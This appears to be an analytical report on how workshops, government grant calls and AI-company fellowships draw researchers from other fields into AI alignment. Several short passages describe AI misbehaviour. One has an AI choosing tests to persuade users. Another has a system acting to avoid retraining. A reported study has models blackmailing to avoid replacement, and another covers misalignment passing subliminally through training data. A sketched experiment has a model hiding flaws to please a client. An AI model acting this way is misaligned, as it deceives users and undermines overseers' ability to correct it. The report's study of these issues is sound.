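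By early December 2026 Iliad did not seem to have announced any cohort that starts in 2027. Two of its Fellowships will run into the new year, one from 2 November to 5 February and the other from 1 December to 5 March (Iliad, 2026). If there is enough money and interest, Iliad hopes to run Intensives every month in both London and the San Francisco Bay Area. With 30 students in each Intensive, that would be 720 a year, about ten times the number the PIBBSS fellowship had trained by mid-2026. Teachers can lecture to larger groups, but mentors can't advise ten times as many fellows, so most graduates would need somewhere to go other than a mentored fellowship.

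### What a workshop can be shown to cause

| Event | Length and attendance | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| ALife workshop, 2023 | Not published | "Promising connections" |
| Guaranteed Safe AI, Berkeley, April 2024 | One day, by invitation | A position paper the next month |
| First ILIAD, August 2024 | One week, about 120 people | Nine workshop papers |
| National Science Foundation grantees and others, Philadelphia, February 2025 | One day | A report proposing a research agenda |
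| Safety-Guaranteed LLMs, Berkeley, April 2025 | Five days | Recordings and an organizers' recap |
| FAR.AI, Seoul, July 2026 | One day, nearly 200 people | An organizers' recap |

The clearest results of these workshops are documents. On 26 February 2025, researchers with grants from a National Science Foundation program on safe autonomous systems met other researchers who study AI safety at the University of Pennsylvania. Their working-group discussions became the report *Science of Safe AI* (2025). It is harder to establish what effect the report has had.

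Guaranteed Safe AI covers methods that aim to give quantitative guarantees about an AI system's safety. Even the position paper on this approach may have depended less on the workshop than it seems. On its page about the *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, FAR.AI calls the paper a result of the event, but also says that the scientists there had "independently converged" on the idea. The paper appeared within six weeks of the workshop, with co-authors from about a dozen institutions, including MIT, Oxford and PIBBSS (Dalrymple and Skalse, 2024). A day together probably helped a scattered group agree on a name and a common statement. That is much weaker evidence that a workshop can persuade people who don't already agree.

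It is similarly unclear whether the nine papers in ILIAD's proceedings began at the Lighthaven event or were finished beforehand, because the organizers did not say. IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) praises the Simons workshop for connecting current challenges with visionary solutions, but organizers write similar things about most events.

None of these organizers seems to have published a follow-up survey asking participants months later what they did differently, and there is no public list of people who took alignment posts after attending. Individual histories can also mislead. *Theory and AI Alignment* is the published version of a talk Aaronson gave at a UK AISI alignment workshop. As a quantum computing theorist, he looks like the kind of person such workshops are for. But he began working on alignment during two years' leave at OpenAI, which was followed by a three-year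 grant for a group at the University of Texas. Anyone who counted the workshop's outsiders as its recruits would wrongly include him.

Career changes are a poor measure for short events because they are rare. If 2% of similar academics would move into alignment within two years anyway, and a good workshop raised this to 5%, an evaluator would need about 590 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller step, such as drafting something with a person from the other field, is easier to measure. If 30% of participants did this within six months, compared with 10% of those who did not attend, about 62 people in each group would be enough. ILIAD already turns applicants away, so it could draw lots for the last places and send everyone in the draw the same short survey.

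### A two-day agenda for complexity theorists

Complexity theorists study how much time, memory or interaction it takes to solve a problem. They make a good test case because there is already a theorem about debate, an alignment method, stated in terms of complexity theory. A proposed workshop would bring together 24 theorists and six alignment researchers just after a conference such as STOC, when the theorists are already in town.

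| Time | Session | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 9:30 | One talk: how people train AI models, and where their judgment fails | Background only |
| 11:00 | Pairs prove the debate theorem from an exercise sheet | Background only |
| 14:00 | Why the theorem fails for real debaters; three open problems, one page each | A choice of problem |
| 15:30 | Six groups, each with one alignment researcher, simplify a problem | A question small enough for one morning |
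| Day 2, 9:30 | Groups work | A lemma, a counterexample or a reason to stop |
| 13:30 | Each group explains what its simplified version leaves out | Weak projects end here |
| 15:00 | Remaining groups write one page: conjecture, tasks, date of first call | **Next step: a joint paper** |
| 16:00 | Participants fill in applications with organizers in the room | **Next step: a course, fellowship or post** |
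| 16:45 | Survey, which the organizer repeats after six months | Evidence about the workshop |

The exercise on the first morning requires no knowledge of neural networks. One debater claims to know the result of a computation with a million steps, and the judge has time to check only one. The opponent asks for the state of the computation halfway through, then says which half contains the error. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after 20 rounds a single step remains for the judge to check. Arguments like this show that a judge with limited time can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation took. This result assumes that the debaters can find the halfway state, but real debaters often can't, which makes room for obfuscated arguments, whose errors the honest debater can't locate. The groups can then ask which arguments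 an honest debater with limited computing power could still win.

The schedule has only one long talk because people can watch talks at home, and the students on the first Intensive liked exercises and varied activities. It sets aside 45 minutes for applications because people who go home meaning to apply often don't. Iliad's common form takes about ten minutes. A doctoral student might apply for an Intensive, and a recent graduate for the two-year post in mathematics for AI safety at the Fields Institute, which *PrincInt PIBBSS opportunities* advertised for 2026, if it is offered again. The organizer should check beforehand which programs are open.

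Professors are unlikely to want a fellowship, so the page written at 15:00 matters more for them. The organizer could set aside $3,000 for each of the six groups to meet again. This would cost up to $18,000, the same as one Iliad fellow's allowance for three months.

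## Writing a funding call for scientists outside machine learning

A theorist who leaves a workshop with a promising conjecture usually needs a grant to work on it for a year or two. A grant lets her stay in her own department, but she won't have a mentor nearby, so the funder has to give much of the guidance in the call itself. UK AISI's Alignment Project is a good case to study because UK AISI published the project's topic lists, the contents of its application form and its rules on costs.

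### Stating problems in the applicant's own terms

UK AISI arranged its research topics by academic discipline, including information theory, complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. It advises readers of *Our priority research areas* to skip straight to their own field. UK AISI chose areas that it thought AI safety researchers underrated, and it welcomed proposals on other problems too. The lists for some disciplines are much more detailed than others, mostly because UK AISI's staff and collaborators had worked on those areas. Writing such a list takes someone who knows both the discipline and alignment. Cecilia Wood, who wrote one of them, had come into alignment through a fellowship.

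The economics list, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, covers topics familiar to economic theorists, such as contracts, persuasion and collusion. Its best entries start from a known theorem and point to the assumption that fails for AI. One starts from a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll, who showed that when an employer doesn't know everything a worker could do, the safest contract pays the worker a fixed share of output.

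Suppose the worker gets half of what a project produces. The employer knows of one project that produces 100 and takes effort the worker values at 10, so the worker would gain 40 from it. The worker will only switch to something else if they expect to gain at least 40 from it, so it must produce at least 80 on average, and the employer expects to keep at least 40 whatever the worker chooses. But this assumes that no action can do the employer serious harm. Suppose the worker can also take an effortless gamble that produces 200 half the time and loses 10,000 the other half, and the employer can't make the worker share the loss. The worker expects 50 from the gamble and takes it, leaving the employer with an expected loss of 4,950.

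An AI agent might be able to take actions like this, so UK AISI asks what the best contract would be when the employer must weigh usefulness against the chance of disaster. An economist can start work on that question immediately. UK AISI also notes that economic models usually give the sender of a message fixed preferences, whereas a developer can retrain an AI system after seeing what it did. A system that can predict this may act to avoid being changed, which gives theorists a new problem to model.

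The cognitive science list starts from the problem of raters who know less than the model they judge, and assumes that any AI assistants they have are also weaker than that model. One of UK AISI's questions is whether giving raters more time to reflect is worth getting fewer ratings. If a rater is right 70% of the time after one minute and 75% after three, a majority vote of three one-minute raters is right 78% of the time, which is more accurate than one slower rater for the same total time. This holds only if the raters' mistakes are independent, but people with the same biases tend to make the same mistakes, and a psychologist would know how to measure that overlap.

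### Money, time and eligible costs

The Alignment Project offered £50,000 to £1 million per project and would consider more. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), projects should generally last 6 to 24 months, or four to six months if UK AISI funded them directly. If a postdoctoral researcher costs a British university about £100,000 a year with overheads, £50,000 pays for one person for six months and £1 million pays for five people for two years. Some actual awards were near each end of that range. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a machine-learning research center in Tübingen, has a grant that supports five full-time researchers for two years. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian awards of 165,000 Canadian dollars each, or roughly £90,000, for one year with a possible second.

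A wide range of grant sizes makes sense for a call to many disciplines. An economic theorist may need little more than funding for a doctoral student and some time away from teaching, while anyone who trains models needs computing power, which the funders offered separately as credits.

The rules on costs suited newcomers less well. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* invited people "just beginning to explore" the subject, but the funders would not pay for training because they expected teams to have the necessary skills already. A physicist who needed three months to learn how language models work could not spend the grant on a course, but she could pay an outside consultant with that knowledge to collaborate. That may be enough for one project, though it does less to prepare the physicist to do the next one without help. A funder that wants new alignment researchers could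 let first-time applicants spend, say, a tenth of the grant on learning.

Lead applicants also needed an employment contract with their institution for the whole grant, which ruled out most doctoral students and independent researchers. A researcher who moved to another university would lose the grant agreement. These rules would hardly affect professors with permanent posts, but they could prevent a postdoc whose contract ends soon from applying, even though she has more reason to change fields.

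### A short first stage

In the first application, applicants wrote up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget, and listed up to five earlier pieces of relevant work. A scientist who had never written about AI could therefore find out whether the funders were interested without writing more than about 1,200 words.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Some of the rates below are upper limits because they are calculated from 800 applications.

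| Stage | Proposals | Rate at this stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| First application | More than 800 | – | 100% |
| Shortlist | 101 | At most 12.6% | At most 12.6% |
| Grant | 60 | 59.4% | At most 7.5% |

About 19 in every 20 unsuccessful applicants were rejected at the first stage, before they had written a full proposal. Those who got through had a better than even chance of funding, so it was reasonable for them to spend a month on the full version. Asking all 800 applicants for full proposals would have wasted far more of their time and would probably have discouraged the people least sure that they belonged.

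The first stage was also quick. UK AISI planned to announce the shortlist one week after the deadline, although it set that date before it knew how many people would apply. If two people had each read every application for 20 minutes, the reading would have taken about 530 hours, or a full week's work for 13 people. Under that pressure, a reviewer might easily reject an unfamiliar idea because the first paragraph didn't make its relevance to alignment obvious.

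Applicants who failed at this stage got no individual feedback. That is understandable with about 700 of them, but it is a loss for a program meant to interest new people. An economist who gets only a rejection can't tell whether her question was irrelevant, already answered or in need of a small change to make the shortlist. A reviewer could have indicated which of these applied in a few seconds. UK AISI did invite people to revise their proposals for a later round.

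### Help with proposals, and independent review

Each shortlisted applicant worked with a research sponsor, an expert from UK AISI who helped refine the research question, methods and budget. The guidance allowed four weeks for this. A sponsor can be especially useful to an outsider, who may have a good technique but know little about where alignment researchers are stuck. In the economics example, a sponsor could tell a contract theorist which disasters developers worry about and which a contract could plausibly prevent.

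The sponsors also reviewed the first-stage applications, but UK AISI kept them off the panel that assessed the full proposals. It wanted to avoid "advocacy bias", since someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will want it to win. Individual funders in the coalition could also score proposals by their own criteria.

Reviewers judged whether a project was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. A proposal had to pass all five tests, so one with an independent 80% chance of passing each would have only a 33% chance of passing them all. The rule is also likely to be harder on outsiders, who may be strong on innovation but unable as yet to explain how a developer would use the result. A sponsor can often fix that weakness in a month but can't do much for a proposal that lacks an original idea. It might work better to let a very good score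 for innovation make up for a poor one on relevance at the first stage, and to apply the full rule only at the second.

The choice of reviewers matters just as much. At least one alignment researcher and one researcher from the applicant's field should read every full proposal. An alignment researcher may be impressed by a model that any economist would recognize as a textbook exercise, and an economist may admire a theorem whose assumptions no AI system satisfies. The reviewer from the applicant's field should judge whether the work is good by that field's standards, and the alignment researcher should judge whether anyone in alignment would do something differently because of it. The seven expert advisers whom UK AISI lists for the fund include theoretical computer scientists and a professor of psychology and neural science, but no economist or physicist. Their job was to guide the fund's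 direction, so the list is weak evidence of who sat on the panel.

### After the award

Projects were supposed to start within two weeks of signing the agreement. At an information session, applicants asked how they could recruit a researcher in that time. Universities often take months to hire someone. The funders normally paid monthly in arrears, once a team had reported on its milestones. A large university can wait for payment more easily than a small nonprofit can.

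The more unusual part of the offer was access to experts. UK AISI could provide an experienced alignment researcher for a team to "bounce ideas off" throughout the project, and teams and sponsors agreed how often they would talk. For economists with no alignment researcher at their university, a monthly call might be worth more than another £20,000, because it could stop them from spending a year on a version of the problem that nobody else cares about.

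It is unclear how much the funders awarded in the first round. When UK AISI announced the first grants in February 2026, it said £27 million was available in total, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. A government press release of the same day, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, also describes the money as "made available" and says a second round was still to come. UK AISI's website now says the first round awarded over £27 million. The average grant was £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to 60 projects, and smaller if the funders kept some back for the second round.

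That round was due to open in summer 2026. A repeat is now unlikely this year, so applicants who had planned to revise and resubmit must wait for one of the other academic grant programs that UK AISI expects to run. It is also too early to judge the first round by its results, because only the shortest projects could be complete by now, and a two-year project that began in early 2026 will finish in 2028.

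### Two winning projects

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design is the economics of choosing rules so that self-interested people behave well under them. Information design is the study of what someone should reveal to influence another person's decision.

A standard model of persuasion shows how an AI system can influence a user's decisions without lying. Suppose the system writes 100 programs, of which 30 work, and the user accepts any program with at least a 50% chance of working. Without further evidence, the user would reject them all. But the system is allowed to choose how the programs are tested, and it picks a test that passes all 30 working programs and 30 of the 70 broken ones. The user knows exactly how the test works, but a program that passes now has a 50% chance of working, so the user accepts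 all 60 that pass. Debate and other oversight methods have to deal with this kind of influence as well as with false statements.

Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues plan to study how an AI system's behavior adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs follow. They will also study "memory design". A developer can make a system forget selectively, which an employer can't do with a worker. For instance, a system with no memory of earlier tests might be less able to detect when it was being tested again.

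Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Today's optimizers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, had already developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, with G. Bruno De Luca. It treats training as the motion of a particle over a landscape in which lower ground means fewer errors. Most optimizers behave as if there were friction, so the particle slows down and stops. In the new method, the particle keeps its total energy and continues moving, and physicists know how to calculate how much time such a particle will spend in each region.

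The grant pays for tests at a meaningful scale, including one of whether a change to the attention blocks of a transformer, the design behind most language models, speeds up training. The researchers will then see whether they can steer training toward "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones". This is the step that matters for alignment, and it is much less certain than the others. Even a perfectly predictable optimizer would help only if researchers could tell which regions of the landscape contain the aligned models.

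### How many of the winners were outsiders

UK AISI says the 60 projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, but it doesn't give the number from each in its announcement. We can make a partial count from the 11 projects that UK AISI or the winners' institutions described in news items. We count a project as led from outside if its named leaders work mainly in a discipline other than machine learning, computer science, engineering or statistics.

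Four of the 11 qualify, including the two projects just described. In the third, the economists Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak are studying trust and misalignment between people and AI, according to the Toulouse School of Economics notice *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). Yonatan Kahn, a physicist in Toronto, leads the fourth and plans to train models on simulated particle-physics data. Because the researchers know exactly what process generated the data, they can check whether a model has learned that process or only a pattern that resembles it.

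Whether three more projects count as led by people outside machine learning depends on how one classifies statisticians. John Duchi, who holds a post in statistics and electrical engineering, leads a study of the data needed to capture people's honest preferences (Stanford MS&E, *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*). Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang in Alberta, who both already hold national research chairs in AI, lead the other two. Jiang works on failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. If a model fails once in a million uses, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of finding the problem. Statisticians have standard tools for rare events that AI evaluators seldom use.

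The remaining four clearly come from within AI. One is a second Stanford project, led by Ben Van Roy, who works on reinforcement learning. Another is led by Zhijing Jin, another Canadian chairholder in AI. The other two are LawZero, founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the ELLIS Institute team, whose leaders already ran AI safety groups.

The share of outsiders is 36% on the strict rule and 64% if statisticians count as outsiders. Neither figure necessarily holds for all 60 projects, because universities and funders choose which winners to publicize, and an economist working on AI is more newsworthy than another machine-learning group. We can safely conclude only that outsiders led at least four projects. A funder could settle the question by asking applicants for their department and doctoral subject, and publishing the totals for applicants and winners.

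### Old research under a new name

Academics are used to describing the same research in whatever terms a funder prefers. If Bergemann and Morris would have written the same papers with money from a national science agency, the alignment grant has changed only the papers' introductions. The Alignment Project's terms favored teams that already had a project ready, which may have encouraged this kind of relabeling. Applicants had six weeks, most of them in August, to write a proposal. They could not charge for training, and they had to be ready to start almost at once.

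The grants seem partly to continue earlier work. The economics list cited two works by Bergemann and Morris before they won their grant, Silverstein's optimizer already existed, and Ganguli had received alignment funding from another source in 2022. But existing tools are often what funders want from a cross-disciplinary call, and a tool's age matters less than whether the grant changes what its owner does with it. Silverstein and Ganguli might well have tested their optimizer on larger models without the grant, since every AI company would like a better one. It is harder to see who else would have paid them to find out whether it can steer a model away from misaligned solutions. I am less sure whether funding made a difference for memory design, because economists might find the question interesting for its own sake.

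How much relabeling matters depends on the funder's goal. A funder who wants ideas can accept relabeling if the ideas are useful. But if the goal is to recruit new alignment researchers, the funder gains very little when grantees return to their previous funders after the grant ends.

A funder can check several things before making an award:

- Ask for the applicant's closest earlier paper or proposal, and a short account of what is different this time.
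- Cross out every sentence about alignment and see whether the experiments or theorems would change.
- Ask what alignment researchers should do differently if the result comes out one way, and what they should do if it comes out the other.
- Look in the budget for a new hire, a new collaborator or time released from other work.

None of these checks is conclusive. Kahn's plan to simulate particle collisions would probably survive the second check unchanged, but knowing whether models learn the true process behind their data could be useful for alignment. A funder could reasonably treat a failed check as a reason to talk with the applicant.

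A funder can also ask whether the work would happen anyway. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a separate scheme, the Challenge Fund, whose terms call for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project's five criteria include no requirement this explicit. Applicants have a reason to say the work would not happen otherwise, so their answer is weak evidence unless something else, such as the budget, supports it.

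A funder can get better evidence two years later by asking the 41 shortlisted applicants who missed out, all of whom had written full proposals, whether they did the research anyway. The smaller the share who did, the more the grants changed. Comparing these applicants with the 60 winners would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 28 percentage points, which is large but not implausible when the grant pays for the project directly. The winners had stronger proposals on average, so the fairest comparison is between applicants just above and just below the funding line, though that leaves fewer people to compare.

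### How far other funders looked beyond machine learning

Open Philanthropy, long the largest philanthropic funder in AI safety, had earlier tried to bring academics into alignment by recommending $15.7 million for alignment projects that used deep learning systems. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists a total of $16.6 million for the same call, perhaps because it includes at least one extra recipient. Open Philanthropy grouped the grants by research direction, such as interpretability or better human feedback. Most of the named recipients were computer scientists, though Ganguli also received a grant. The call reached people outside alignment, but few outside machine learning. Open Philanthropy issued another call for technical safety research in 2025 and has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

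ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, looked further outside machine learning for its £59 million Safeguarded AI program. ARIA's *Funded projects* introduces the teams as experts in category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), formal verification and "sociotechnical integration". The teams came to work on an approach that ARIA had already chosen, building AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. That makes it easier for outsiders to see where they fit, but if the approach fails, most of the portfolio may fail with it. The Alignment Project, by contrast, spread its money over many approaches.

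It is harder to tell whether Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that also backs the Alignment Project, draws in researchers from outside machine learning. The titles in its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* cover dynamic games, formal verification and morally guided decision-making, alongside more familiar studies of how to attack and defend AI agents. A title can show where a method came from, but not whether anyone from that field is involved, because a computer scientist can use game theory without having worked with an economist.

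The Alignment Project appears to have made the widest appeal of these calls. Its initial £15 million was already large for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year. (Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder.) AI companies have also run open calls, such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants.

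### Open calls and nominations

Some funders don't use open calls. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that runs the Alignment Workshops, makes grants only to people others have nominated. This saves a lot of work. If each of the Alignment Project's 800 applicants spent 15 hours on the first stage, the 740 who got nothing spent about 11,000 hours in total, or roughly six years of full-time work. A nominated researcher may need only a conversation and a short plan. The funder can also approach people who would never have read a call.

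The drawback of nominations is that nominators recommend people they know. An alignment researcher asked for an economist will probably think of Bergemann, Morris or someone they met at a workshop, and is unlikely to think of a lecturer in another country with a relevant unpublished theorem. An open call gives such people a way to be considered, though it doesn't guarantee that they will win. The Alignment Project drew applications from 42 countries and made awards in eight.

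A funder could combine the two by asking people in the home field, such as journal editors or summer school organizers, to suggest researchers, then inviting those researchers to send the same 1,200 words as everyone else. The panel would not know who had been invited. After one round, the funder could compare how often invited and uninvited applicants reached the shortlist to decide whether the nominations were worth the effort.

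## Grants and fellowships paid for by AI companies

AI companies also fund researchers from other fields, and can offer them what most universities can't, such as mentors who train frontier models and a possible job afterwards. But the companies also sell the systems being studied, so an academic who takes their money should find out who chooses the research question, who can publish the results, and what happens if the company loses interest.

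### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In December 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, launched a $10 million grant program with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could receive $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

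OpenAI asked grantees only for a brief email every quarter and expected them to make their results public at the end. It hoped to pay students' computing money directly to them so that their universities couldn't decide how to spend it. It offered a shared Slack workspace and planned to hold office hours, but it didn't give each grantee a mentor. That may be enough support for a machine-learning researcher, but someone from another field would probably have needed more, such as the help that the Alignment Project's research sponsors give.

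OpenAI wanted people who were new to alignment, but not necessarily new to machine learning. Its call described alignment as "a solvable machine learning problem". The first topic it listed was weak-to-strong generalization, which uses a weak AI model as a stand-in for a human supervisor. Suppose a small model labels test questions correctly 70% of the time, and a large model trained on the true answers would reach 90%. Researchers instead train the large model on the small model's labels, including the errors. If it reaches 80%, it has recovered half of the gap, which suggests that a strong model can learn the intended task as well as its supervisor's mistakes. A computer scientist could start on this quickly. Scalable oversight, another topic on the list, would have given a psychologist more to do, though OpenAI didn't mention experiments with people there.

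OpenAI's pages on the program don't give the number of applicants or grants. The budget could have paid for at most 100 grants of the minimum size, or 66 student fellowships. One winner was Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Virginia (*UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems*, 2024). OpenAI does not seem to have published an evaluation, a list of papers the grants produced, or a count of the winners who were new to alignment.

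### What happened when the team closed

If OpenAI replied within the four weeks it had promised, the winners heard by mid-March 2024. Two months later the company dissolved the Superalignment team, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

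At least one grant continued after the team disbanded. The University of Virginia announced Meng's project four months later, in September 2024, and described the work as about to begin. OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowship after its first year, but it doesn't seem to have held another round. A student starting a five-year doctorate would have had to find funding for the other four years elsewhere.

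OpenAI had already changed its plans once before the launch. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk about the team's first paper, Burns (2023) mentioned more than $2 million in prizes. According to a note on the talk's page, OpenAI dropped the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants.

Staff departures may matter as much to an outsider as the loss of money. Leike and Collin Burns both helped set up the Fast Grants, and by 2026 both were listed as potential mentors for a fellowship at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. A grantee who had counted on their advice could have lost it even if the funding continued.

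### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic announced its Fellows Program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would work full-time for six months from March 2025. Anthropic aimed it mainly at mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety, but accepted applications from any background. It wanted every fellow to be the first or joint first author of a paper by the end of the program. By late 2026 more than 200 people had taken part, and the standard length of a fellowship had fallen to four months.

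In a 2026 advertisement, Anthropic offered fellows $3,850 a week in the United States, or about $65,000 over four months, and roughly $15,000 a month for computing. Each fellow costs around $125,000, excluding the mentor's time. Fellows work remotely or in a shared office in Berkeley or London. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for them, so a physicist in Germany or India must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

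Mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow picks one and develops it with the mentor. In one project, fellows discovered "subliminal learning". They had a model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model developed a preference for owls too. Misalignment could be transmitted in the same way. The effect persisted even when the researchers rigorously filtered the data, but it only occurred if both models came from the same base model. Anthropic presents this as a typical project, which suggests that the program suits outsiders who can train models. A biologist could have thought of the idea, but testing it requires training many models.

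Anthropic's phrase "regardless of previous experience" refers to research experience. Applicants don't need a doctorate, publications or a background in machine learning, but they must be fluent in Python programming and pass technical assessments. USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school's careers service, recommended the program to students about to graduate. A physicist who simulates galaxies probably meets the requirements already, but a moral psychologist with deep knowledge of human judgment does not if she analyzes her surveys without writing code.

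Anthropic mentions successful fellows from physics and mathematics, as well as computer science and cybersecurity, but gives no numbers, so readers can't tell how many came from outside computing. The company has an application from every fellow and could quickly count them.

The program has five tracks for January 2027, one of them in economics and policy. Anthropic requires Python on this track and treats experience in economics or policy only as a plus, so the track is less open to social scientists than it sounds. According to *Anthropic Fellows Program, The Anthropic Institute (Economics & Policy)*, a copy of the advertisement on the job board WFH.team, the company wants people who can take direction "rather than needing to pursue a predetermined research agenda". Possible projects include measuring AI's effects on jobs and looking for early signs that AI has begun to improve itself.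 Most of this work is policy research, not alignment research.

### Paying philosophers to test Claude

Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship, which it advertised in October 2026, is much more clearly for people from other fields. Applicants must have, or be close to finishing, a doctorate in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law, or have equivalent research experience. They must also use Claude and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in their daily work. The fellowship pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, so an economist would earn at least one and a half times as much as on the economics track over roughly the same months.

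Anthropic planned to make offers by 20 November for a full-time program that runs from 12 January to 8 May 2027. A professor who teaches in spring would have had less than eight weeks to find someone to cover their classes. Postdocs, people finishing a doctorate and academics already on sabbatical could accept more easily.

Much of the work is writing evaluations and reinforcement-learning environments. Each environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers, and developers can train a model on it to score higher. In Anthropic's examples, a philosopher writes hard cases in ethics or the theory of knowledge, and a policy scholar drafts cost-benefit tasks with a scoring guide. An economist might write problems in identification, which means working out whether data can show that one thing caused another.

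An identification problem on its own tests ability, but the economist could turn it into an alignment experiment by changing one detail. Suppose Claude reviews 100 studies, each with one known flaw, and reports 90 of the flaws. The economist then submits the same studies with a note that the client hopes the results hold up, and Claude reports only 60. Claude can evidently find most of the 30 it left out, so the drop measures whether it will tell a client something unwelcome. Training Claude on more identification problems might raise its score without the note but not eliminate the drop.

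A better argument for counting the fellowship as alignment work is that Anthropic wants Claude to reason well about questions that have no single checkable answer, and it includes AI safety among them. The hardest alignment questions are of this kind, and researchers increasingly use models to help with them. A model that could spot a bad argument about, for example, whether a safety test proves anything would be useful. But the same skill could make Claude's mistakes more convincing, and the people checking its work might not notice them. Whether the fellowship helps alignment will depend on how much time the fellows spend finding ways to catch persuasive wrong answers, which the advertisement doesn't list among the sample projects.

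A philosopher who wants to do alignment research could still take the fellowship, but should agree on the project before leaving another job. Anthropic promises a "concrete, scoped project" and discusses possible directions during selection, which would be a good time to ask about the project.

### Other company offers in 2026

OpenAI opened the OpenAI Safety Fellowship in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) welcomed applicants from social science, among other backgrounds, and listed ethics as one of its priority areas. Fellows must produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. The first cohort finishes on 5 February 2027, so it's too early for results.

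OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported on the company's closure of its safety teams. The timing is weak evidence that the fellowship was a response, because OpenAI could hardly have arranged mentors, dates and office space that quickly, though it probably knew in advance that the article was coming. The Next Web raised the more important question of whether outside fellows can replace a company's own alignment researchers. Fellows can't do all of the same work, because without internal access they can't examine a model before its release.

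Thinking Machines Lab, which releases models that anyone can download, offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the company asks for ways to filter dangerous material out of training data without discarding harmless science, and notes that labeling such data often takes scarce expertise. A chemist or virologist could help with that. The credits don't pay a salary, so the grant suits someone who already has one.

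Companies also fund outsiders through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients. The California Institute of Technology received a grant for a system to detect dangerous proteins designed to imitate others. This brings biologists into AI safety, but the project aims to prevent the misuse of AI rather than to align it.

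For comparison, the table includes a fellowship from a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship*, which gave academics a summer in San Francisco to redirect their research toward AI. The figures for OpenAI's Safety Fellowship come from a Particle.news summary titled *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*.

| Fellowship | Length | Pay per week | Support for research |
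|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment (students), 2024 | One year | About $1,400 | $75,000 for the year |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | Four months | $3,850 | About $15,000 a month for computing |
| Anthropic, Conceptual Reasoning, 2027 | Four months | About $6,000 to $10,000 | Claude and internal evaluation tools |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026–27 | Nearly five months | $3,850 | About $15,000 a month in credits |
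| Center for AI Safety, 2026 | Twelve weeks | About $2,100 | Events with AI researchers |

### Is company money worth taking?

Access to models, the most obvious reason to work with a company, is a weaker reason than it seems. Anthropic's regular fellows mostly use open models and public services, and OpenAI's fellows have no internal access. With enough money, both groups could do much of the same work at a university. The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship offers internal evaluation tools but involves the least alignment research.

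Computing money and mentors are stronger reasons to join. Anthropic's program gives a fellow about $60,000 for computing over four months, which few philosophy or biology departments would provide. A mentor who trains models every day can also tell a newcomer within minutes that an experiment won't work. Job prospects are another reason, since over 35% of past fellows later joined Anthropic full-time.

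The main objection is that the company sets the agenda. Anthropic wants projects that fit its research priorities, and its mentors propose them. Anthropic can reply that its fellows have published unflattering results. Fellows put 16 leading models, including Anthropic's, in simulated companies where they could send emails. When the models faced replacement or a conflict of goals, some models, from several developers, resorted to blackmail. Anthropic still advertises the result. This is decent evidence that fellows can publish bad news about AI models in general. It is weaker evidence that they can pursue projects that might embarrass Anthropic alone, and there is no public record of the projects that mentors don't propose.

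A funder can also shape research without editing it. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) thanks Meta for travel grants and states that the company "had no editorial input". But Meta, which was then releasing its own models openly, also organized the workshop where the project began, and so helped decide who would discuss the question. OpenAI was less involved when it gave money to the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute ran the selection, and OpenAI said its gift would not influence the choice of projects, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*.

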